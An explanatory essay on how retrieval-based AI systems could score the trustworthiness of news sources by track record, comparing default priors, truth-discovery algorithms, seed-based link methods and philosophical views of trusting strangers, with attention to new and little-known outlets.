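# New and little-known sources in systems that score trust by track record: default priors, early advantage and missing evidence

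## Scoring sources by a rule instead of a list

Many AI systems now answer questions by searching a collection of documents, often the open web, and writing a reply from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Readers can look up the pages behind a reply, but sources vary widely in accuracy, so the builder needs a way to set how much the system trusts each one. One option is for a person or company to examine sources and list the reliable ones. The other is to apply a stated rule to every source, usually by checking what each has published and counting what was right and wrong. Trust that comes from such a rule, without the designer judging particular sources, is procedural trust.

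If a rule scores sources by past performance, a site that opened last month has nothing to score, but the system still has to rank it. The builder must supply a starting value, which affects how often readers see the site and how soon anyone checks its work.

### Why a builder might refuse to write a list

Lists of vetted material improve the sources behind an answer. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested an Icelandic public service before the country's referendum on reopening talks to join the European Union. The service answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of about 670 vetted articles and once from the open web. Experts flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed, almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the archive's articles far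 less often, and only for being out of date. But the archive had no articles from after 2013, and it contained nothing useful for many of the questions.

Even so, the researchers hesitate to recommend an approved list to a public body. They write that such a list "concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains the list", and people disagree about what makes a source trustworthy.

The American company NewsGuard shows how far that disagreement can go. Its journalists rate news sites out of 100, and it sells the ratings to advertisers and AI companies, among others. It gave a score of 20 to the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump. Newsmax accuses NewsGuard of trying to deprive conservative media of advertising, according to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation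 in May 2025, and NewsGuard sued. The agency withdrew its demand for documents in April 2026, after NewsGuard had been forced to produce more than 40,000 pages, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). In October, NewsGuard was still in an appeals court over a condition that the agency had attached to an advertising merger, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). An AI company that buys such ratings, or writes its own, becomes partly involved in this dispute.

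NewsGuard also shows that a list can be partly rule-based. Its raters apply nine published criteria to every site, but the AI company receives a verdict on each outlet that still depends on a rater's judgment.

American developers who sell to the government have another reason to be cautious about hand-written lists of good and bad newspapers, which are easy to complain about. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) tells agencies to buy only language models whose developers do not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in the outputs. The order does not forbid lists, however, and it tells officials to let vendors comply by disclosing such judgments.

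Lists also leave out most sites. NewsGuard's staff have rated thousands, while the web holds many millions, and the people who compile ratings tend to begin with outlets in languages they can read. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how AI models judge news brands, measures credibility with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and describes that standard as "itself contested and Anglophone-centric". An outlet in a language with few speakers may be missing from a list only because no rater has looked at it.

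There is also an argument of principle for using a rule. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considers how programmers should give values to a very powerful AI when their own values may be badly wrong. He asks readers to imagine that the AI is being built by people whose beliefs they find abhorrent, but who sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. These people would never take advice to adopt the reader's beliefs, so the advice has to be general enough to help them despite their errors. Readers should then follow it themselves, since they may have errors they cannot see. Yudkowsky describes programmers who write in their own criteria for picking out the wise as "taking over the world by proxy".

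The essay is about values, not news sites, but its reasoning carries over fairly well. No opponent would accept the advice "trust the outlets I trust," but people with very different reading habits could advise one another to check what each outlet publishes and keep count. The analogy weakens because someone still has to decide what counts as a correct claim and what score an outlet with no record should get.

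### From claims to a score

A rule-based system repeatedly collects claims, checks them, updates the score of whoever made them, and uses the scores to choose what to show.

A source is whatever the system scores as one unit. This is usually a website or outlet, but Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, note that it can be as small as one social media account or one politician. The size of the unit matters. In the Icelandic study, the news portal Vísir received eight flags, and every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece sent in by a member of the public. A system that scored all of Vísir as one source would count those flags against the newsroom.

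A claim is a statement definite enough to be true or false, such as a date, a vote count or the name of a company's owner. A scored claim is one that a person or a program has checked and marked true or false, and a source's track record is the set of its scored claims. Exposure is how often the system shows, cites or relies on the source.

Checking claims is the slow step. *MEDIAREF* (2026) cites an estimate that verifying a single claim can take a journalist a full day, so a record of twenty claims could take a month of work. *MEDIAREF* supports another approach, the media background check, which summarises a source's ownership, politics and editorial practice without scoring its claims one by one.

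To avoid the cost, researchers have looked for ways to score sources by comparing their claims. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015), these methods give more weight to sources that are right more often, and are more likely to count a statement as true when sources with more weight support it. Both the weights and the true statements are unknown at the start, so the program guesses one, computes the other, and repeats until the numbers settle. A simple majority vote can pick the wrong answer. When the survey was written, the most common height for Mount Everest in Google's top results was 29,035 feet, which the survey gives as wrong, while Wikipedia's 29,029 was in the minority.

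Hwang and colleagues built a version for language models. Every source begins with a weight of 1. The program answers a set of factual questions from each source's documents separately, then uses a weighted vote to choose the answer to each question. It computes how often each source's answer matched the winning one, leaving out questions for which the source had nothing relevant. It rescales these shares to widen the gap between good and bad sources, uses the results as the new weights, and repeats the vote. When a user later asks a question, the program checks the sources in order, starting with the highest score, and stops once it has found a few with relevant documents.

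The researchers tested the scoring on three real sources, using published fact-checks as the standard. For one politician, whose statements were true 16.5% of the time, the program estimated 17.5%. For an account that posts breaking news, the actual figure was 73.8% and the estimate was 66.0%. They attributed the less accurate estimate to a shortage of other sources reporting the same recent events. This is a serious limitation for local news, where only one outlet may cover an event.

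### The update rule

Once claims have verdicts, by whatever means, turning them into a score takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a source starts with *a* imagined correct claims and *b* imagined errors. After *s* real claims have proved correct and *f* have proved wrong, its score is

score = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

With a = b = 1, a source's score starts at 1/2. One correct claim raises it to 2/3, and a second raises it to 3/4.

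*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed the rule with a = b = 1 for rating traders in online markets. In its worked example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give a score of 8/10, or 0.8. This is lower than the raw success rate of 0.875 because the score also counts the two imagined outcomes.

The formula comes from probability theory. Let *p* be the chance that any one of the source's claims is correct. Since *p* is unknown, the system uses a Beta distribution to describe how likely each value between 0 and 1 is, with a height at each point proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). The chance of seeing *s* correct claims and *f* errors is proportional to p^s × (1−p)^f. Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, with parameters a + s and b + f, and the score is its average. When a = b = 1, the starting distribution is flat, so every level of accuracy is equally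 likely. The derivation assumes that *p* stays constant and that one error does not make another more likely. Real outlets change owners and editors, so Jøsang and Ismail add an optional "forgetting factor" that reduces the weight of old results.

The starting pair (*a*, *b*) is the default prior, which determines how much the system trusts a source before scoring any of its claims. This initial trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The sum *a* + *b* is the prior strength, which determines how much evidence it takes to change the trust value noticeably. A source starts at 0.5 whether *a* = *b* = 1 or *a* = *b* = 10, but to reach 0.75 it needs two correct claims in a row with the first prior and twenty with the second.

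| Track record | Score if a = b = 1 | Score if a = b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No scored claims | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 correct, 0 wrong | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 9 correct, 1 wrong | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 180 correct, 20 wrong | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The choice of prior makes up most of a source's score when its record is short and hardly matters once the record is long. A source with few or no scored claims is in a cold start, which is the usual situation on the open web. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt at Google to score websites by the correctness of the facts that software could extract from them. The data covered 26 million sites, but by the model's own estimate, the software had correctly extracted five or more facts from only 5.6 million of them, about a fifth.

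### The new outlet

Suppose a news site opened a month ago and publishes in a local language with few speakers, mostly on council decisions, land disputes and the regional hospital. Suppose also that this new outlet is as accurate as a large English-language outlet that has been publishing for decades. Nine in ten of each outlet's checkable claims are true.

Fact-checkers have scored 200 of the established outlet's claims and found 180 correct. With a = b = 1, its score is 0.90. The new outlet has no scored claims, so its score is 0.50. We assumed the two outlets are equally accurate, so the whole gap comes from how much each has been checked.

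The formula reflects the uncertainty about the new outlet, whose Beta distribution has a standard deviation of 0.29, against 0.02 for the established one. That information is lost when the next stage of the system sorts sources by score alone. In most of their experiments, Hwang and colleagues consult the four highest-scoring sources that have something relevant. Under this rule, the new outlet would be consulted only on subjects that fewer than four higher-scoring sources cover, and a source that is never consulted may never be checked.

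### New, little seen and known to be poor

A source can rank near the bottom for three different reasons. It may be new, meaning it began publishing recently. It may have low visibility, which can be true even of a village weekly founded in 1950. Or it may be known to be poor, because people have checked a fair number of its claims and found many of them false. The first two reasons apply to the new outlet, but nobody has any evidence that it is poor.

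Dong and colleagues give the clearest evidence that little-known sites can be reliable. They drew 100 websites at random from those their method scored above 0.9, checked facts from each by hand, and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a site's standing, above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. These results show that a system that used popularity as a stand-in for accuracy would miss many reliable sites and promote some bad ones. They don't show how many obscure sites are accurate, because the researchers picked the 100 sites for their high scores.

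Designers still conflate the conditions. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's closeness to the question by a trust value for its type of source: 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated posts and 0.35 for "unknown". A document of unknown origin therefore ranks below an anonymous user's post that matches the question equally well, and below a news article that matches the question only half as well.

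The scheme did help on the designers' small collection of health documents, raising the share of relevant results in the top five from 0.48 to 0.72. A low value for unknown sources may be prudent in medicine, but the designers acknowledge that 0.35 is an assumption, and they did not check any unknown sources to arrive at it. When they let the values adjust over ten queries, the value for unknown sources stayed at 0.35 because no document of that type had reached the top five.

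A single score can hide the difference between a source with no record and one with a bad record. With a default prior of a = 1 and b = 3, every source starts at 0.25. A site with 10 correct claims and 30 wrong ones also scores 0.25 (11/44), so it ranks level with a new source. If each then publishes two claims that prove correct, the new source rises to 0.50 and the other to 0.28. A system that stored the number of scored claims beside the score could distinguish an empty record from a bad one, although it would still need a policy for the empty ones. An empty record also doesn't prove that a source is innocent, since, as Jøsang and Ismail note, a participant with a bad reputation can change its name and start afresh.

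Someone has to choose a new outlet's starting score, even though the rule was meant to keep the designer's opinion of particular outlets out of the system. The score may then stay where it started, because only checked claims can change it and the system may seldom show the outlet to anyone who would check.

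## What trust an unknown source gets by default

Rewriting the update rule separates a default prior's level, which is the starting trust value, from its strength. Let *m* be the level, *k* the strength, *n* the number of scored claims and *r* the share of those claims that were correct. Then

score = (k × m + n × r) / (k + n)

The score is a weighted average of the starting level and the source's own record. The starting level has weight *k*, the strength of the prior, and the record has weight *n*, the number of the source's claims the system has scored. The two count equally when *n* equals *k*.

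### Four priors compared

| Prior | Level | Strength | Score after one error | Score after nine correct claims and one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

After a single error, the scores range from 0.25 to 0.73, but after ten claims they range only from 0.79 to 0.86. Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives the lowest score after one error and the highest after ten claims, because the record changes the score quickly when the prior is weak.

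The three priors that start at 0.50 give an unknown source the same score but make different assumptions about sources in general. Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior, puts 41% of its probability on sources that are right less than 10% of the time or more than 90% of the time. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), puts 20% there, and Beta(2, 2) puts about 6%. A designer who thinks the web consists mainly of careful publishers and outright fabricators therefore has a reason to prefer the Jeffreys prior.

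Beta(8, 2) is much more optimistic, since it implies that only about 2% of sources are wrong more often than they are right. The established outlet still scores 0.90, but the new one now starts at 0.80 instead of 0.50. A site set up to publish fabrications also starts at 0.80, and its score would fall to 0.50 only after six errors in a row.

Most of that tolerance comes from the strength of the prior. Beta(0.8, 0.2) also starts every source at 0.80, but its strength is only 1, so one error lowers the score to 0.40. A designer can therefore give new sources a high score and still have it fall quickly after an error. However, honest sources can also lose half their score through bad luck, since an outlet that is right nine times in ten has a one-in-ten chance of getting its first scored claim wrong.

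### Equal weights, which let the majority decide

According to the survey by Li and colleagues, most truth-discovery programs, which score sources by comparing their claims, give every source the same weight at the start. The first round is then an ordinary majority vote, whatever the size of that weight.

Later rounds can overturn the majority's verdicts, but they start from them. In the survey's example, three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two list Kenya for Barack Obama, and one lists Hawaii. All three give different answers for Mahatma Gandhi, so he has no majority answer and is left out of this count. On the other five politicians, including Obama, the Hawaii source and one Kenya source each agree with the majority four times, and the other Kenya source agrees twice. If the program weights each source by its share of agreement, Kenya wins the second vote too, by 1.2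 to 0.8.

Hawaii can win that vote only if the weakest source has a negative weight, so that its support counts against a claim. Weighting by the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), gives a negative weight to any source that is right less than half the time. Hawaii then gets 1.39 and Kenya 0.98. The other Kenya source's score falls in the next round, and the program settles on the right answer. Whether it is safe to start all sources with equal trust therefore depends partly on the formula that turns trust into votes.

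Li and colleagues say that equal weights work well when most sources are good, but that this is often not the case, because sources copy one another and publish outdated information. They cite an information-extraction task in which 62% of the true answers were each found by only one or two of the 18 competing systems. To avoid starting from the majority view, some designers now begin with a small set of claims whose truth they already know, or with a trusted outside source.

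Equal weights are fairly favorable to the new outlet because its vote counts as much as any other source's, but this helps little when it is the only source reporting a council decision.

### Knowledge-Based Trust and its default of 0.8

Google's Knowledge-Based Trust treated an unknown site as right 80% of the time by default. Dong and colleagues ran it on data from July 2014, using the extraction software of the time, and described its steps in enough detail to show the default's effect.

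The program works with three-part facts, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Sixteen software extractors pulled 2.8 billion of these from more than two billion web pages. Extractors misread pages far more often than the pages are wrong, so attributing every wrong fact to the site would unfairly lower the scores of careful sites. Dong and colleagues therefore jointly estimate what each page actually states, which facts are true, and how accurate each site and extractor is.

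The program starts by giving every site an accuracy of 0.8, and every extractor a 0.8 chance of finding a fact that is on the page and a 0.2 chance of reporting one that isn't. It then repeats four steps until the numbers settle.

1. It estimates what each page states. Every extractor that reports a fact adds to a total, and every extractor that misses it subtracts, with better extractors counting for more. In the worked example, four of five extractors find "USA" on one page, for a total of 11.7, which converts to a probability of almost 1. On another page only one weak extractor finds "USA". The total is −9.4, and the program treats the report as a misreading.
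2. It estimates which facts are true. A site with accuracy *A* adds ln(nA / (1 − A)) votes to each fact it states, where *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. If *A* is 0.6 and *n* is 10, each site has 2.7 votes. Four pages that say "USA" then outvote two that say "Kenya" by 10.8 to 5.4, and the probabilities come out at 0.995 and 0.004.
3. It gives each site a new accuracy, which is the average probability of the facts on it. Facts that the site may not really have stated count for less.
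4. It rates the extractors again in light of what it now thinks the pages state.

Many pages contain too few facts for this to work. In the data, 74% of pages yielded fewer than five. Dong and colleagues therefore merge small units into larger ones. The smallest unit is one kind of fact on one page, such as dates of birth. If a unit has fewer than five facts, the program combines it with the same kind of fact from the rest of the site, and if that is still too few, with the whole site. For example, three units from one site with two facts each, covering dates of birth, places of birth and gender, become a single unit with six facts. The program also splits units with more than 10,000 facts, mainly to save computing time.

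Merging helps the obscure pages of a large site, because they can be scored using evidence from the rest of the site. It does little for a small site with only three facts, which has no larger source to merge into and so still has little evidence to be scored on.

The starting value mattered more than the merging. Dong and colleagues measured the squared error of the program's probabilities against known answers. With the 0.8 default, the error was 0.105, and merging reduced it to 0.090. When they started each source at its measured accuracy on facts in Freebase, a public database, the error fell to 0.054 without any merging. Freebase also supplied many of the known answers, so the comparison may exaggerate the gain. The researchers say that an informed start helps most when each source has little data, which follows from the averaging formula above.

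A source could have the default trust of 0.8 and still have no influence on the result, because the program could ignore a source whose score never moved from its starting value. In the unmerged run with the 0.8 default, about 15% of the extracted facts received no probability.

In the hand check, the researchers looked at ten facts from each of 100 high-scoring sites. A site passed if at least nine of its facts were correct, correctly extracted, relevant to the site's main topic and non-trivial, and 85 sites passed. None of the 15 failures was due to false facts. Twelve sites failed because too many of their facts were trivial, as when a Hindi film site repeatedly states that its films are in Hindi. A high score was therefore good evidence of accuracy, though some sites earned it with trivial facts.

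### Does the peak at 0.8 come from the default?

Across the 5.6 million sites with at least five usable facts, the most common score was about 0.8, the same as the default, and 52% of sites scored above that. The match may be a coincidence, since many websites could well be right about four times in five, but the voting formula gives a reason to doubt it.

Suppose that only one site states a certain fact, and that the extractors have read it correctly. The site adds ln(nA / (1 − A)) votes, and each of the *n* other possible answers has none. Turning votes into probabilities gives

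nA / (1 − A) ÷ [nA / (1 − A) + n] = A

When only one site states a fact, the probability that the fact is true equals the accuracy that the program had already assumed for the site. A site that states only such facts would start with an accuracy of 0.8, get a probability of 0.8 for each fact, and stay at 0.8, however many it published and however many were false.

A second site covering the same fact changes the result sharply. With *n* = 10 and both sites at 0.8, agreement raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.99, and disagreement cuts it to 0.45. The model assumes that sites do not copy from one another, so one site that scrapes the new outlet's articles could make the outlet's reports look almost certain. Dong and colleagues call copying an unsolved problem at this scale.

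The paper does not state whether the scores in its distribution came from a run that started at 0.8 or from one that used Freebase, so the cause of the peak is unclear. Running the program again with a default of 0.6 would help to identify it. If the peak moved to 0.6, many of the scores would be little more than the designers' assumption.

### Seeds, and newcomers who start at zero

Other algorithms give all of the initial trust to a few chosen members, called seeds, and let it spread from them. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), designed one for file-sharing networks, where people download files from one another's computers, or peers. Each peer counts its satisfactory downloads from every other peer, subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, and changes negative results to zero. It then divides by the total, so that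 its opinions add up to 1. The program combines these opinions, giving more weight to peers that others trust:

new trust = (1 − a) × (opinions of all peers, weighted by their current trust) + a × p

Here *a* is a constant below 1, and *p* divides a fixed amount of trust among the "pre-trusted" peers, such as the network's designers and first users, and is zero for everyone else. If nobody has downloaded from a newcomer, the other term is also zero, so the newcomer's trust is 0. Kamvar and colleagues list it as a design requirement that newcomers should gain nothing from being new, since peers with bad records could otherwise come back under new names.

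One good upload can raise a newcomer's trust above zero. If a trusted peer has made ten downloads, all satisfactory, and one came from the newcomer, the newcomer receives a tenth of the trust that peer passes on. But a peer that has supplied more bad downloads than good ones also counts as zero, and Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot distinguish it from a stranger.

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) separates ordinary web pages from spam using seeds, a few pages that an expert has checked. In the first version, good seeds score 1, bad seeds score 0, and every unchecked page scores 1/2 because nothing is known about it. The next version passes trust along links, since good pages seldom link to spam. Trust shrinks with distance from the seeds, and each page's trust is divided among the pages it links to. A good seed with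 two links gives half of its trust to each linked page, and one with three links gives a third, so a page with links from both receives 5/6.

The final algorithm drops the starting value of 1/2. The approved seeds share all the initial trust, and every other page starts at zero and stays there unless a chain of links connects it to a seed. Gyöngyi and colleagues used fewer than 200 seeds to score 31 million sites.

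A trust score of zero of this kind does not necessarily mean that a page is bad. Gyöngyi and colleagues would accept a score for which a value above some threshold indicates that a page is good, while a lower value indicates nothing about it. Such a score is useful to a person looking for safe pages, but a search engine that sorts by it will rank the unconnected page with the spam.

The choice of seeds then determines which newcomers can receive trust. Wu, Goel and Davison point out in *Topical TrustRank* (2006) that a seed set may cover the web's topics unevenly and that TrustRank favours larger communities. They divide the seeds by topic and compute trust separately for each topic. This would help a local outlet only if a chosen seed were close enough to link to it.

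Designers still use seeds, sources whose reliability is already known, to score news sites. In *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024) mapped the links among about 17,000 English-language news sites. They gave +1 to sites known to be reliable, −1 to sites known to be unreliable and 0 to the rest, then let these values spread along the links. The resulting scores correlated strongly with journalists' ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

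Burdisso and colleagues classify a site as reliable if its score is above zero and unreliable otherwise. A new site with no links to or from known sites stays at zero, so it is classed as unreliable. In one version of the method, a site gains trust by linking to reliable sites. An honest new outlet or one that fabricates stories could raise its score above zero this way in an afternoon.

### Giving small records less weight

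Seeds and fixed priors both require someone to choose a starting value. Li, Li and colleagues tried to do without one in *A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data* (2014). In their data, most sources make only a few claims and a handful make thousands. Programs that score such sources by their raw success rate give a source with one claim either a perfect score or the worst possible one.

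Leaving out small sources discards too much data. In a collection of city populations from Wikipedia's edit history, the researchers dropped every source with less than 1% as many claims as the largest source. This removed a fifth of all claims and left 12% of the entries with none. The researchers also reject a fixed prior, arguing that nobody knows how to choose its strength and that one value will not suit sources whose records differ so much in size. The second objection is weaker than the first, because a fixed prior already has less influence as a record grows.

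Their method measures how far a source's claims tend to fall from the truth, using the variance of its errors. For a numerical claim such as a population, the error is the difference between the source's figure and the program's current best estimate. The program then computes a 95% confidence interval, meaning a range that would contain the true variance in 95% of repeated samples. It takes the upper end of the range, the worst plausible case, and makes the source's weight inversely proportional to it:

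weight ∝ χ²(0.025, N) / (sum of squared errors)

*N* is the number of claims, and χ²(0.025, N) is a standard statistical value that is far below *N* when *N* is small and close to it when *N* is large. A source with two claims gets about 2.5% of the weight it would get if the formula ignored uncertainty, one with ten claims about a third, and one with 200 about 81%.

In the researchers' example, two sources have the same low error variance, 0.1, but one has made 200 claims and the other only two. The confidence interval for the error variance runs from 0.08 to 0.12 for the source with 200 claims and from 0.03 to 3.95 for the source with two. When the researchers divide the weight among four sources, the first gets 0.94 and the second 0.03. A third source, with 200 claims and an error variance of 3, also gets about 0.03. Its weight is slightly higher than that of the two-claim source, even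 though its measured variance is thirty times higher.

This caution improved the results. Thousands of people used a phone app to answer 2,103 questions from the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*. The method chose the wrong answer on 4.9% of the questions, compared with 9.8% for a majority vote and 8.7% for the best rival method. On the hardest questions, its error rate was 20%, compared with 45% for the best rival. The typical error on city populations also fell, from 1,425 to 1,203.

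Using the upper end of the interval has much the same effect as a low default, although Li and colleagues present it as a way to avoid priors. If they had used the lower end, the small source in the example would have received more weight than the large one. They also assume that sources do not copy or make errors on purpose, which is reasonable for quiz players but less so for political websites. Their tests measured whether the combined answer was right, so they do not show that small sources received fair scores. Ignoring an accurate small source may barely affect the combined answer when large sources cover the same question, but it matters more when no other source does.

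Later work kept the estimator and brought back explicit priors. *Open Knowledge Enrichment for Long-tail Entities* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) collected facts from the web about obscure people and things, and used the same upper limit to estimate each website's error. It also gave every candidate fact a Beta(5, 5) prior, as if five earlier checks had found it true and five false. It calibrated the websites on facts about famous people and things that were already in a database. A site that covers both film stars and minor actors can therefore build a record on the stars, but a newspaper that covers only its own district can't, because the database has little to compare it with.

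### Trusting strangers

Philosophers have long disagreed about when a listener may believe a speaker they know nothing about. Some think the listener may believe the speaker unless there is a reason for doubt. Others think the listener first needs a reason to trust the speaker. These views are about when a belief is justified, so they don't supply a number, but each suggests how to choose a default.

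In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Thomas Reid argued that people naturally tend to speak the truth and to believe what they hear. If the mind began evenly balanced between belief and disbelief, he reasoned, nobody would accept anything they were told until they had examined it, and most people could find reasons to believe only a tiny part of it. Children would be the most sceptical, since they have the least experience, but in fact they are the most trusting. Reid thought that experience later teaches people whom to doubt. His view corresponds to a prior with a level well above 0.5 and a strength low enough for experience to change it.

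C. A. J. Coady extended the case in *Testimony* (1992). He asks readers to imagine a community whose reports never match the facts. A visitor could not learn what the words meant, and so could not identify them as reports. Wherever people share a language, there must therefore be some general connection between what they say and what is true. This is a good argument against starting every speaker near zero trust, but it concerns speech as a whole, and a language can survive even if many websites are dishonest.

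In "Content Preservation" (1993), Tyler Burge argues that a person is entitled to accept any intelligible statement presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons against it. Intelligible speech is a sign of a rational speaker, and rational speakers generally aim at the truth. The entitlement does not depend on evidence about the particular speaker. Burge was writing when fluent text nearly always had a human author who meant something by it. Now that anyone can generate thousands of readable articles, fluency is much weaker evidence that a speaker is trying to get things right.

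Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) contains what is probably the best objection to default trust. A man in a forest sees an alien drop what seems to be a diary in English. He has no particular reason to doubt the diary, but he knows nothing about these aliens, including whether they write diaries truthfully or whether their words mean what English words mean. Lackey thinks it would be irrational for him to believe what he reads. A defender of default trust can answer that such deep ignorance is itself a reason for doubt. That answer narrows default trust considerably, because the default then holds only where the listener already knows something about speakers of that kind.

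In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argues that people rely on testimony only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. This view can support a high default, though readers often take it as sceptical. If nine in ten reports of a certain kind have proved true, the next one from an unknown speaker deserves about 90% confidence.

A designer can follow Hume quite literally by using the sources that the system has already checked. Their average accuracy, *m*, becomes the level. If *v* is the variance of their true accuracies, the matching strength is

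k = m(1 − m) / v − 1

If checked sources average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.12, the prior's strength is about 10, which gives Beta(8, 2). With the same average but a standard deviation of 0.3, the strength drops to about 0.8. When sources differ widely, their average is a poor guide to any one of them, so a source's own record should quickly outweigh the default.

Coady argues against Hume that nobody has checked enough reports to establish such an average. One person can verify only a tiny share of what others say, and anyone who appeals to humanity's experience is relying on testimony again. A scoring system has a similar problem, because its average comes from the sources that someone chose to check, and unknown sources may be quite different.

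In "Against Gullibility" (1994), Elizabeth Fricker argues that a rule of automatic trust would let people believe almost anyone. She says a listener needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular subject, and gets them by watching for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. The listener doesn't have to prove that testimony in general is reliable. On this view, no single default suits every stranger. A system that followed it would examine each source before relying on it, perhaps starting with facts such as the source's age or ownership.

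However, people are poor at noticing signs that a speaker is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments in "Accuracy of Deception Judgments" (2006) and found that people told lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If watching a speaker helps so little, it can hardly supply the grounds for trust that Fricker requires, and listeners who believe they are being careful may be trusting by default. Fricker's approach works better for judging competence than honesty. A reader may be unable to tell whether the new outlet is lying about a council vote, but can often find out whether its reporter was present.

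## Reasons for starting unknown sources low

A designer can give three reasons for starting unknown sources low. Dishonest publishers can drop a bad name and come back as newcomers, machines write much of what new sites publish, and most people have never heard of the sites that invent stories. These reasons concern unknown sources in general, so the low score penalizes an honest newcomer however accurate its content is.

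### Cheap identities

A bad record deters a publisher only if the publisher can't get rid of it. Registering a new web domain takes minutes and usually costs less than $20 a year, and a system that scores domains will treat the new one as a new source. Researchers call switching identities to escape a bad record "whitewashing", and EigenTrust starts newcomers at zero to prevent it.

Whitewashing limits how far any system can penalise a publisher. With the Beta(8, 2) prior, a fabricator whose score has fallen can return to 0.80 by registering a new domain. The default is therefore close to the lowest score the system can enforce.

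Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what this costs honest newcomers. In their model, the members of a large group meet in random pairs, round after round, and each player decides whether to cooperate or cheat. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
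| You cheat | 2 | 0 |

A player always scores one point more by cheating than by cooperating, although two cooperators do better than two cheats. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of new ones arrive. Players can look up what each name has done, but they can't tell a new arrival from an old player with a new name.

If players must keep their names, cooperation is easy to sustain. Everyone cooperates with newcomers and players in good standing, and cheats anyone who broke this rule in the previous round. This fails if players can change names for free, because a player can cheat, collect two points, and return in the next round as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates.

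The group could deter rational cheats by threatening to stop cooperating forever after a single offence. But in a large group, somebody will soon cheat by mistake or for fun, and cooperation would then end.

A convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" can survive such mistakes. Newcomers cooperate, established players sometimes cheat them, and a newcomer who puts up with this counts as established from the next round. In Friedman and Resnick's examples from real markets, eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and when two strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the one without a reputation had to send a card first.

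The dues must be just large enough to make a new name unprofitable. Let *q* be the chance that an established player cheats a newcomer. An established player meets a newcomer with probability α, and gains an extra point with probability *q*. A newcomer meets an established player with probability 1 − α, and with probability *q* gets −1 instead of 1. In any round, being established is therefore worth more than being new by

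αq + 2(1 − α)q = (2 − α)q

A cheat gains one point now and loses this amount in the next round, if still in the game, which has probability 1 − α. Cheating stops paying when

(1 − α)(2 − α)q = 1

If a tenth of the players leave each round, *q* is about 0.58, and a newcomer can expect to earn roughly nothing in the first round. Whenever an established player cheats a newcomer, the pair earns one point between them instead of two. This lowers the average payoff per player from 1 to

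1 − α / (2 − α)

That is 0.95 when a tenth of the players leave each round and 0.89 when a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick prove that if fewer than three in ten leave each round, no equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player would gain by abandoning alone) does noticeably better in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes. Honest newcomers and returning cheats look identical, so deterring the cheats also penalizes the honest newcomers.

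This is a good argument for giving newcomers a lower score than sources with good records, but it supports only a limited penalty. Dues in the game last one round, and everyone who pays them then becomes a full member. A new outlet's low score lasts until someone checks the outlet's claims, however long that takes.

The model also assumes that players care about later rounds. This is fairly accurate for a site that depends on steady advertising income. But the operator of a site built to spread one false story before an election has little interest in the site's reputation afterwards. A low default can still help by reducing how many people see the story, but it doesn't change the operator's incentives.

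### Making names expensive

A system could trust newcomers if new names cost more. Friedman and Resnick consider an entry fee, which a cheat would have to pay again for every new name. If all players were equally wealthy, the right fee would let everyone cooperate with newcomers.

The fee works badly when some players are much richer than others. In one of their examples, a tenth of the players leave each round, and a wealthy player minds losing a given sum only a hundredth as much as a poor one. The fee must then be about 111 points to deter the wealthy player, but a poor player can expect to earn only 10 points before leaving, so the poor players would stay out.

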